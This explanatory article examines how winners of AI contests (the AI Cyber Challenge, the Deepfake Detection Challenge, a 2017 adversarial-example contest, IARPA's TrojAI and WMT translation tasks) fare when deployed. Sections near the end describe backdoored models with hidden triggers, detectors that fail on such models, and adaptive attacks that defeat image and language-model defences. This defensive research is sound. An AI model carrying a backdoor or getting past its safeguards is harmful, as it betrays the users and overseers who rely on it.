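DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, tried to design a contest that would produce winning systems people would use. It ran the AI Cyber Challenge with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. The targets were widely used open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Of the 42 entrants, seven teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the competitors, reconstructs the final from the teams' code and the organisers' records.

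Most of the systems combined fuzzing with language models to find flaws. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It needs a harness, a small test program that passes each input to one part of the software. The language models read the code for likely flaws and wrote inputs that random alteration rarely produces, such as valid PDF files containing a particular kind of form. An input that triggered a crash or other forbidden behaviour served as proof that the flaw was real. The system then had a language model write a patch, rebuilt the software, checked that the input no longer caused the problem and usually ran the project's own tests.

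The organisers based the points on how much developer time each result would save or waste. A patch earned up to 6 points, a proof up to 2, and a judgement of whether another security tool's warning was correct up to 1. Teams could also group findings that belonged to the same flaw, gaining up to 7 points if the grouping was right or losing up to 7 if it was wrong. Late results earned less, and a system's total for a project fell if many of its submissions were invalid. Before this penalty, the team Theori had more points than the eventual runner-up, but only 32% of its patches were valid and it finished third.

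However, a system lost only 6% of its points on a project if half its submissions were wrong. The people who maintain open-source projects are unlikely to be so forgiving. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the foundation's project manager Jeff Diecks recalls that it had advised the organisers for years to reward systems that made maintainers' work easier. Some projects still found it too aggressive when teams submitted AI-written patches without first reporting the problem.

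The final was a technical success. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That figure is a running cost and excludes two years of development. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won $4 million with its system Atlantis, which scored 393 points, while the security company Trail of Bits scored 219.

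Reliability explained most of that gap. Preparing one version of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems. Another team, Lacrosse, lost its main scheduling machine when it ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second at proving flaws but finished sixth, because an error in its patch-submission code lost it most of its points for patches. Atlantis kept scoring throughout, although it too failed silently on one group of projects. This contest penalized poor engineering, which most contests don't. In its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Trail of Bits had described its system for the final as "essentially a from-scratch rebuild" of its semi-final entry, and listed reliability and adjustable running costs among the reasons.

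### Why other people could not run the systems

The rules required the finalists to publish their code, and *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, says they would also receive support to commercialise it. DARPA offered another $1.4 million to integrate the systems into real software. Some teams used their own systems afterwards. Diecks reports that the team 42-b3yond-6ug found bugs in code related to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that the maintainers accepted some of its patches. Another team, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, did the same for CUPS, a printing system.

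Outsiders had much less success. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven published systems and identified three barriers. Most of the researchers were at Georgia Tech, and they were presenting their own remedy, but they give specific details.

- **Duplicated infrastructure.** Every team had built its own machinery for limiting spending on language models, rebuilding software and testing patches. Whenever a cloud company or model provider changes its service, seven sets of code need the same repair.
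- **Dependence on a cloud set-up that has since shut down.** The teams had written their systems for the contest's environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and called Azure directly to add capacity. Four other teams later published a version or a guide for running their systems locally.
- **Monolithic design.** None of the systems let a user take out one component. Someone who wanted the bug finder from Atlantis and the patcher from Trail of Bits would have had to rewrite one of them inside the other.

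The contest had encouraged the second barrier by giving each finalist $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers did not want a lack of resources to limit what teams tried. The prize paid for building the seven systems, but no one had taken on the yearly cost of keeping them working. Andrew Chin, who leads the OSS-CRS project, named this lack of long-term maintenance as an obstacle in a Georgia Tech announcement (2026). *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026), a set of slides for a community meeting, lists two of the published systems as archived, three as showing no activity and two as active.

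OSS-CRS is a framework that provides the machinery bug-finding systems have in common, so it only has to be built once. Each system runs in isolated containers on an ordinary computer, with its own limits on processors, memory and model spending, and exchanges findings with other systems through shared folders. The researchers moved Atlantis's three bug-finding subsystems to OSS-CRS separately, which took about one, three and more than four person-days. They kept the main bug-finding logic but dropped several auxiliary parts. One of these, which worked out inputs by solving equations about the program's paths, had caused compatibility problems and produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

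Eight person-days is very little compared with two years of development. But the people doing the work included members of the team that built Atlantis, and they report that it required understanding the system's internal structure. An outside company would have had to learn that structure first. AI coding tools may help less with this than with writing the code. The Fuzzing Brain team had AI write over 90% of its system, which let a small group finish fourth, but whoever maintains such code still has to know how it works.

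In their March 2026 preprint, the researchers called all seven systems largely unusable outside their original teams. In the version they presented in August, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) say this only of most of them, and report moving components from every finalist into the framework. They also lowered their count of previously unknown bugs found with Atlantis, from 10 bugs in 8 open-source projects to 7 bugs, one of them serious, in 6 projects. In the preprint's tests, each project got 24 hours on half of a 32-core machine and at most $50 of language-model use. The tests did not compare Atlantis with an ordinary fuzzer given the same time, so they show that the winning system works on one computer but not how much its complexity improves the results.

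The framework joined the Open Source Security Foundation in April 2026. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, credits it with finding 25 vulnerabilities across 16 projects, apparently from a broader search. He also reports that when the OSS-CRS team checked 630 AI-generated patches by hand, 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated test. Better infrastructure doesn't remove the need for this manual checking. If a team submits patches without checking them, the maintainers have to check them instead.

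### Compare elaborate and simple agents at the same cost

The finalists' systems relied heavily on agents, language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as code search. An agent's developer can often raise its score by letting it make more attempts or call more models, so a ranking by accuracy alone rewards spending. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton compared simple strategies with elaborate agents that had scored well on a set of short programming problems. One simple strategy asked the model again, with a little more randomness, whenever its program failed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and the most expensive elaborate agent cost more than 50 times as much.

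Retrying suits short problems with ready-made tests, because the program can tell at once whether an attempt has failed. The Princeton group's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covered a wider range of work, including web browsing, scientific tasks and customer service, and reported cost beside accuracy. Its 21,730 runs with nine models cost about $40,000, or slightly under $2 each. Having a model reason for longer did not improve accuracy in most comparisons. Newer models may respond differently, but a deployer can repeat the comparison cheaply by giving the simplest workable agent the same budget as the elaborate one.

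Zhang and colleagues did something similar for the AI Cyber Challenge. They ran plain fuzzing on the 63 planted flaws and gave two fairly simple patching agents the inputs that triggered them. Fuzzing found 34 of the flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 for about $120 of model use, and a minimal agent taken from Atlantis patched 31 for about $222. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied only these techniques would have ranked among the top three.

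That estimate makes the simple methods look somewhat better than they are. The researchers tested them under laboratory conditions, counted a flaw as solved if any of three runs succeeded, and didn't require the patching agents to find the flaws themselves. Six of the seven contest systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and together the seven patched 16 that neither simple agent had managed to patch. Most of the contest systems also had a smaller share of wrong patches. Manual review rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches that had passed the automated checks, and 46% of the minimal agent's. Only 16% of the patches that Atlantis submitted were wrong, though the sets of flaws differed. Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team did worse than either simple agent. More than two thirds of their patches were invalid, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects.

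Atlantis had eight patching agents and stopped as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed its checks. Running several agents to patch software is easier to justify than running 75 models to predict a podcast's listening time, because a patching system runs them only after it finds a flaw, and each wrong patch it avoids saves a maintainer time. A method that has to run on every request, as many AI safeguards do, must cost much less per use.

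## Test the method on conditions the contest left out

A method with the right score and an affordable cost can still fail on data the contest did not include. Contest data usually come from one collection gathered at one time, with nobody trying to make the method fail. A score can drop after the contest for three reasons.

A contest-winning method can do worse in use for three reasons. The first is overfitting to the leaderboard, which Netflix guarded against with a private test set. The second is distribution shift, where the data a method is used on differ from the data it was built or scored on, as when videos come from a new kind of camera. The third arises in fields such as fraud, spam and AI misuse, where an opponent may study the method and change tactics until it fails. Detecting each cause requires a different comparison.

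| Cause | What to compare | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the leaderboard | Public test cases and fresh cases from the same source | Heavily tuned methods get worse, but a method nobody tuned does not |
| Distribution shift | Cases from the contest's source and cases from elsewhere or later | Most methods get worse, tuned or not, and the ranking may change |
| An opponent who adapts | Average result against fixed attacks and the worst result after someone has worked on this method | The average stays high while the worst case collapses |

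### Overfitting to the leaderboard is usually small

Statisticians had reason to expect serious overfitting. Suppose entrants try t methods on a test set of N cases. If they design all the methods before seeing any scores, luck can inflate the best score by roughly √(ln t / N). If they design each method after seeing the earlier scores, as they can on a leaderboard, the error could in theory reach roughly √(t / N). With 10,000 cases and 1,000 methods, that is about 3 percentage points in the first situation and 32 in the second.

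Real contests come nowhere near the higher figure. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public scores from about a hundred Kaggle contests with scores on fresh cases from the same source. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Another 2019 study collected new photographs for ImageNet, a set of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the models' ranking on the new photographs was very close to the old one. One explanation, suggested by the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models tend to fail on the same cases, so trying many models gives an entrant few extra chances of a lucky score.

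Organisers can also make overfitting difficult. The organisers of a 2026 contest for detecting faked images released the public test set only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the leading teams' code on a second set that no team had seen, and the ranking barely changed, according to *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026).

A deployer therefore has little reason to distrust a winner just because thousands of teams used the same leaderboard. But the Kaggle study used new cases from the contests' own sources, so it could not show how well the methods would work on data from other sources.

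### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and its partners ran a contest, with $1 million in prizes, that directly tested for distribution shift. Entrants had to detect deepfakes, here meaning videos in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), Facebook paid 3,426 people to be filmed and used some of the footage to make 119,154 ten-second training clips, of which 100,000 were fake.

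The leaderboard used 4,000 other clips, half of them fake. The clips showed people who were not in the training clips, and many had distortions such as blurring or overlaid text. Some of the fakes were made with a new method. The final ranking used 10,000 hidden clips. Facebook made half of them in much the same way, with new people and a few new distortions, and took the other half from the internet.

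Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public clips was 82.56% accurate, and that the winner on the hidden clips, Selim Seferbekov, reached 65.18%. These were different models because the ranking changed between the tests. The entries that finished second to fifth had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard, according to the challenge website.

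Dolhansky and colleagues measured the fall better by scoring each model separately on the two kinds of hidden clip. They used log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a model that always gives a 50% probability of fake scores 0.693.

| Final place | Entrant | Log loss, contest-made clips | Log loss, internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
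| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2 | WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

The winner typically gave the correct answer a probability of 82% on the contest-made clips and 52% on the internet clips. The models had learned to recognise Facebook's fakes much better than other people's. Overfitting to the leaderboard cannot explain the difference, because entrants had not seen any of these clips.

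NTechLab had the best score of the five on contest-made clips but did worse than guessing on internet clips. That reversal is partly arithmetic, because the five had almost equal totals, so an entry that did better on one half had to do worse on the other. Across all the submissions, models that did well on contest-made clips also tended to do well on internet clips. The contest could separate good detectors from bad ones, but its own clips were a poor guide to which of the leading detectors would work best elsewhere.

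Dolhansky and colleagues read the results more favourably, citing the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The best entries reached 0.734 on the internet clips, so they could still partly tell fakes from genuine videos. Much of the log loss came from misplaced confidence, which a deployer could reduce by using a sample of internet videos to adjust the detector's probabilities. But the adjustment would not improve how the detector ranks videos, and an AUC of 0.734 is too low for a platform to remove videos automatically.

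The contest also left out the rarity of deepfakes. Half the test clips were fake, but the researchers note that the share on a real platform may be below one in a million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos. In the contest, 99% of the videos it flagged would be fake. On a platform where one video in 1,000 is fake, a million videos would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only 8% of the flagged videos would be fake. The researchers therefore proposed a weighted precision:

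wP = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of fakes flagged, FP is the number of genuine videos flagged, and α is the ratio of genuine videos to fakes in real use divided by the same ratio in the test. In this example α is 999. When the researchers set α to just 100, the leading entries' precision dropped steeply.

According to VentureBeat, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told reporters that the company would use the findings to improve the detector it was already running, a more modest plan than deploying the winner.

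### Detectors on deepfakes found in circulation

Newer detectors showed the same weakness in later tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) introduced a collection of real and fake media that people had shared on social media or sent to a detection service in 2024. The collection includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

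Some of the apparent shortfall came from poor tuning. In the first tests on the collection's images, three open-source models reached 61% to 69% accuracy after further training on such data, while the best commercial detector reached 82%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% with one of the simpler open-source approaches by choosing its settings more carefully. A deployer who sees a method fail on new data should retrain and retune it before rejecting it.

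Results also vary widely between collections of fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on real political deepfakes, and the best, Reality Defender, was 93.5% accurate. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 new fake images with recent tools, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.6. Ordinary image compression lowered the scores further. A vendor's accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which fakes the vendor used.

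Sharing a video can hide the traces that detectors look for. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated what happens to a clip on social media, including recompression, lower resolution, fewer frames per second and an added news badge. On these clips, the detectors that the researchers had trained from video-capable language models scored near 50% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine videos passed, so a detector that calls everything genuine scores 50%. These detectors came close to doing that, and a platform that tracked only false alarms would have missed the failure.

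### The 2017 contest for defences against manipulated images

None of these sharers was trying to defeat a particular detector. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised a contest for the 2017 meeting of the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS that did include opponents. It concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Some teams submitted programs that altered images, and others classifiers designed to withstand the changes.

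In the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers ran 107 defences against 156 attacking programs on 5,000 secret images and ranked the defences by average accuracy. The paper also reports each defence's worst-case accuracy, against the program that harmed it most.

| Place | Entry | Average accuracy | Worst case | Seconds per 100 images |
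|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

A real opponent would not choose an attack at random, so the worst case is the more relevant figure. Ranking by worst case would have given the prize to the entry that finished 24th, which ran three times as fast as the winner.

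The winning team, from Tsinghua University, trained a neural network to remove the alterations before classification. The network was trained to make the classifier respond internally to the cleaned image as it had to the original, rather than to match the original's pixels. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) explains that the entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own cleaning network. The runner-up randomly resized each image and added a random border, so that alterations fitted to one layout would lose their effect. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that adding this step to an existing defence raised its score from 77.3% to 92.4%.

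Both methods failed within about six months of the deadline, 1 October 2017. In February 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that stronger testing had defeated the runner-up's method. In April, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reported that existing techniques had reduced the accuracy of the winner's method to 0%, with smaller changes to the images than the method's inventors had allowed for.

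The later tests were harder because the testers knew exactly how the defences worked, whereas contest opponents could neither inspect the defences nor try images on them. Kurakin and colleagues, who included members of both teams, acknowledged that defences based on cleaning images fail against an informed opponent, but argued that they can work against an uninformed one. The contest scores were therefore sound for opponents with no access, but a deployer has to ask how long opponents would lack it. Both teams published their methods within about two months of the deadline, and anyone can send repeated requests to a public service and study the answers.

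Published defences for language models have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that testers could get past such defences by adapting to them.

### Detecting hidden backdoors in AI models

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran repeated contests in detecting backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by whoever tampered with the model. In each round, teams built detectors using sample models, some with backdoors. The US standards institute NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. Over the programme, NIST prepared 19,264 models, about half with backdoors.

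Most of the winning detectors did poorly on models from other rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in Round 3 but poorly on models from Rounds 2 and 4, and another's did well in Round 4 but poorly on models from both earlier rounds. A third team's detectors improved over time, and some of its Round 4 entries also did well on Round 2 and reasonably on Round 3. These rounds all used the same kind of task. Moving from images to text was harder still and required substantial new work.

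The evaluators also checked for overfitting to the leaderboard by comparing Round 4 scores on the test models with scores on a further holdout set. The test scores were not significantly better. The detectors had instead become too specialised in one round's models, a problem that a holdout set from the same round could not reveal.

Ensembles of detectors were less dependable than single detectors. The evaluators combined the outputs of 5 to 20 leading detectors in two ways. An ensemble had the best score on the test models in all nine rounds they studied, but on the holdout models in only five. From the test models to the holdout models, log loss changed by an average of 14% for the best single detectors, and by 51% and 60% for the two kinds of ensemble. In Round 2, one ensemble's log loss went from 0.267 to 0.716, which is worse than guessing. The evaluators apparently fitted the combining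 weights on the test models, which would have improved the ensembles' scores there. They also found that many detectors made similar predictions, so combining them cancelled fewer errors.

A detector with a perfect contest score can still fail under other conditions. In one language-model round, four detectors perfectly separated tampered models from clean ones. The evaluators then tried them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and in the worst case a detector performed roughly at chance. In an earlier round on question answering, the same change typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05. The language-model comparison used only a dozen such models, so it is better evidence that a perfect detector can fail than of how often this happens.

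### A test procedure before adoption

A deployer can run the following tests on any method. Someone other than the developers should hold the data, and a simple, untuned method should go through the same tests. If both methods get worse, the new data are probably harder or different, but if only the elaborate one does, its developers probably fitted it too closely to the contest.

1. **Use data from later dates.** Collect cases that arose after the method's training data ended. For a deepfake detector, these should include fakes from newer generators, such as the 2,420 clips in *DF26* (2026). Repeat the test on a schedule, because this year's new data will be out of date too.
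2. **Use data from other sources.** Include other websites, devices and groups of users, and process the inputs as the real service would. Report each source separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Then recalculate the share of correct alarms for the proportion of harmful cases expected in use.
3. **Use longer inputs.** The Facebook contest used ten-second clips, but people share much longer videos. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ten-second clips and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one part of 45% of genuine ten-minute videos. Length can cause missed cases as well, and activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states, have failed on long inputs. Test up to the longest input the service accepts.
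4. **Hire a motivated opponent.** Give skilled people who did not build the method a full description of it, enough time and a reward for defeating it. Let them try again after each repair, and record the worst result as well as the average. A contest can do this too. In *DFGC 2022* (2022), some teams made fakes while others built detectors, and the organisers added the new fakes to the public test set after each of three rounds. If the opponents fail, report how much time and access they had, because a better-funded opponent may still succeed.

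## Reduce a winning entry to something usable

A winning method can work well on new data and still be too slow, large or complicated to run. Engineers can reduce it by keeping a few of its components, training a small model to imitate the whole, or rebuilding its central idea in a general tool. Contest organisers can save them much of this work by limiting the computing power an entry may use.

### Keep the components that add the most

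Netflix took this route when it adopted two models from an entry that combined 107 sets of predictions. It looked at the best-performing algorithms, but the models with the best individual scores don't always make the best combination. Suppose models A, B and C have RMSEs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95, and A's errors have a correlation of 0.98 with B's and 0.85 with C's. By the formula given earlier, averaging A and B gives an RMSE of 0.90, while averaging A and C gives 0.89, even though C has the worst individual score.

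Forward selection, the step-by-step method Deotte used to choose models for his stack, can find such combinations. Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used it in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* to build ensembles from libraries of thousands of models, and could optimize for whichever performance measure they chose.

A deployer can use the same procedure but stop adding models when the next one's gain is worth less than the cost of running it. The deployer should then retrain the chosen models to work without the rest of the ensemble. Selecting components also requires that engineers can separate them, a problem OSS-CRS had to solve for the AI Cyber Challenge systems.

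### Distil the ensemble into one model

If an ensemble's advantage comes from small contributions by many models, keeping only two or three will lose most of it. Distillation can preserve more by training one small model (the student) to imitate the ensemble (the teacher). In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil ran unlabelled data through an ensemble and trained a small neural network to reproduce its answers. Some of these networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters, and they were often just as accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the method's usual modern form in 2015. Both groups started from ensembles that needed too much computation to deploy.

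Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, give the loss for language models. For a single prediction it is

L = (1 − α) × (−ln p_y) + α × Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to answer i, and p_y is the student's probability for the correct answer. The first term penalises the student for giving the correct answer a low probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises it for differing from the teacher on any answer. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

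An invented example shows what the second term adds. Two students classify a wildlife photograph, and both give the correct answer a probability of 0.70.

| Answer | Teacher | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| First term, before weighting | | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Second term, before weighting | | 0 | 0.69 |

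Ordinary training gives both students the same loss. Distillation with α = 0.5 gives Student 1 a loss of 0.18 and Student 2 a loss of 0.52, because the teacher's probabilities show that a leopard looks much more like a cheetah than like a truck. The student learns similarities like this from every example, which it could not do from plain labels. On unlabelled data, only the second term applies because there is no label to compare with.

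Many versions also divide the models' raw scores by a temperature, τ, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 changes the teacher's probabilities above to about 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09, so the unlikely answers count for more. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports tests of temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on language models. A temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, worked best, and temperatures above 3 harmed small students most.

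The strongest available teacher doesn't always produce the best student. Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, or word fragments, using 24 teachers. A teacher of the same size that had trained on 300 billion tokens improved the student's accuracy by an average of 4.3% over ordinary training. A teacher nearly five times larger, trained on the same number of tokens, improved it by only 2.8%. Lu and Liu studied single language models trained from scratch, so their figures may not apply to contest ensembles, but the results are a good reason to try more than one teacher.

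Distillation reduces the cost of answering requests more than it reduces upkeep. A company that wants to train a new student on new data must first update the ensemble, so its engineers still have to maintain every model in the ensemble, even though only the student answers users' requests.

### Rebuild the idea in a general tool

A company can avoid much of that upkeep if a widely used tool already does most of what the winner did. XGBoost, the best-known example, builds decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions and assign a number to each resulting group. It adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain. If the first tree predicts 30 minutes of podcast listening and the person actually listens for 40, later trees learn to add the missing 10. The result is technically an ensemble, but one procedure trains all the trees, and engineers can handle them as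 a single model.

Netflix Prize teams had already used this technique, gradient boosting, and companies were using it to predict clicks on advertisements. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) mainly improved the engineering. The program ran more than ten times as fast as popular alternatives on one machine and could process data too large for the machine's memory. It also learned which branch of a tree to use when a value was missing, so users did not have to fill it in.

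Chen and Guestrin counted 17 solutions that used XGBoost among the 29 by top-three teams that Kaggle's blog published in 2015. Eight of the 17 used no other kind of model. All of the top ten teams in that year's KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, also used XGBoost, and they reported that ensembles beat a well-configured XGBoost by only a small amount. Chen and Guestrin created XGBoost, and their counts cover only solutions that teams chose to publish. But Bull, who reviewed the contests of 2022 and 2023, also recommends in *What wins data competitions?* starting with XGBoost or LightGBM, a similar tool, for anything other than images and text.

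### Which to try first

A general tool is the best starting point because it takes the least work, and comparing its score with the winning entry's shows how much the extra complexity achieves. If the gap matters, forward selection can show whether two or three components would close most of it. If they wouldn't, distillation makes sense for a service that handles too many requests, or needs answers too quickly, to run more than one model. The company also needs plenty of typical inputs to run the teacher on, but it doesn't need to label them.

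Whichever version the company chooses, it should repeat the tests on later data, on data from other sources and against determined opponents, because a student model that matches its teacher on the contest's data may not match it elsewhere.

### Translation contests with and without a cost limit

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run both kinds of contest as shared tasks, in which all teams solve the same problem on the same data. The main task rewards translation quality, and large ensembles have done well in it. *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports that human judges ranked the company's ensemble first in all four language directions it entered. *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (Tran, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) describes a later ensemble that covered 14 directions. One passage of the paper reports first place on automatic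 scores in 10 directions, and another reports 7.

Both entries also reranked their translations. The ensemble proposed several versions of each sentence, and in 2021 the team chose the one with the highest value of

log P(t | s) + λ₁ log P(s | t) + λ₂ log P(t)

where s is the original sentence and t a proposed translation. The first term measures how likely the translation is given the original. The second uses a model that translates in the opposite direction to check whether the original could be recovered, and the third uses a language model to check whether the translation reads naturally. The team tuned the weights λ₁ and λ₂ in 1,000 random trials. A live service using this method would have to run all three kinds of model for each sentence.

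Newer entries use computing power differently. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write several translations of each passage and compare them in pairs, then chose the translation with the most votes. With ten candidates, comparing every pair once would take 45 comparisons per passage.

*Findings of the Second Workshop on Neural Machine Translation and Generation* (2018) introduced a task that measured speed and memory use as well as accuracy. Its organisers noted that contests such as WMT's sought the most accurate system regardless of efficiency, while live services needed both. WMT later took up the task, and in 2022 five teams submitted 76 combinations of model, hardware and working conditions for translating English into German. Heafield, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the WMT 2022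 Shared Task on Efficient Translation*, report how each performed on the same machines. The four below ran on one processor core and received one sentence at a time. COMET is an automatic quality score, and higher is better.

| Entry | COMET | Time per sentence | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, wide base model | 0.517 | 79 ms | 162 MB |
| Edinburgh, smaller base model | 0.509 | 18 ms | 32 MB |
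| Huawei, small model | 0.455 | 10 ms | 22 MB |
| Huawei, six-layer model | 0.315 | 6 ms | 11 MB |

The first entry would rank higher in a contest judged on quality alone, but the second scores only 0.008 points lower, takes less than a quarter of the time and is a fifth of the size. Heafield and colleagues identified the fastest and smallest systems at each level of quality and left users to choose, without naming an overall winner, much as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had asked of leaderboards.

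The results also show that the cost of running a system depends heavily on how people use it. Edinburgh's most accurate entry translated a million sentences in 283 seconds on a rented graphics processor, for about 24 cents. When the organisers supplied the sentences one at a time, as a live chat service would, the same job took 53 times as long. Scoring speed also encouraged a new kind of method. The company RoyalFlush entered a system that first writes some of the words in order and then fills all the gaps at once. It took 6 milliseconds per sentence, while an Edinburgh entry of similar quality took 13.

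Ensembles were still used in the efficiency task, but as teachers. The 2022 organisers supplied an ensemble and required entrants to use it. *The RoyalFlush System for the WMT 2022 Efficiency Task* (2022) describes training a student on translations by four large models, as if human translators had written them. *The NiuTrans System for WNGT 2020 Efficiency Task* (2021) describes training a student on the four best translations of each sentence from the team's own ensemble. Distillation is thus standard practice in efficient translation, and a quality contest can supply the teachers even if its winners are too expensive to run.

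By 2026 the task was to shrink large language models, and the most common technique was quantization, which stores each number in a model with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 teams that submitted complete systems, which the organisers ran themselves. Four-bit versions of Google's Gemma 3 took up about a quarter of the original's disk space with almost no loss of estimated quality, and compressed systems ran up to ten times as fast. Teams could also remove the part that processes images, which translation doesn't use, without harming the translations. Removing large parts of the language network badly damaged them, and the retraining teams tried afterwards did not repair the damage.

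A smaller model was not always faster. One of the organisers' baselines, an 8-bit version, was about half the size of the original but ran at about half its speed because its serving software was slow. In another test, the slowest system took about 150 times as long as the fastest, which Gowda and colleagues attribute entirely to serving software. A deployer therefore has to time the whole system, because model size alone is a poor guide to speed. The quality figures are provisional, because the organisers had only automatic estimates made without reference translations, and entrants can game such estimates.

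### NASA's Pose Bowl

NASA went further and had entrants work within the limits of a particular machine in the Pose Bowl, a contest it sponsored for software used by small spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft. In one track, programs had to draw a box around the spacecraft in an image. They had three processor cores, 4 gigabytes of memory, no graphics processor and about one second per image (Moshontz and Qi, *Meet the winners of the Pose Bowl challenge*). They also had to take the images one by one, as they would from a camera. The organisers tested the top three entries on the hardware that inspector spacecraft use and gave the fastest a bonus.

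The winning team ran detectors of three sizes in sequence and then used another model to refine the bounding box. Their method relied on the contest's guarantee that every image contained exactly one spacecraft, which would not hold for a camera in space. The second-place entrant, Dung Nguyen Ba, used a single detector of the same family, trained partly on about 94,000 synthetic images he had made, and won the speed bonus. Lipstein reports in *Life beyond the leaderboard* that NASA later put his entry on a CubeSat, a small satellite, where it ran in real time. Lipstein does not say whether the satellite has flown or why NASA preferred the second-place entry, though speed and simplicity are plausible reasons.

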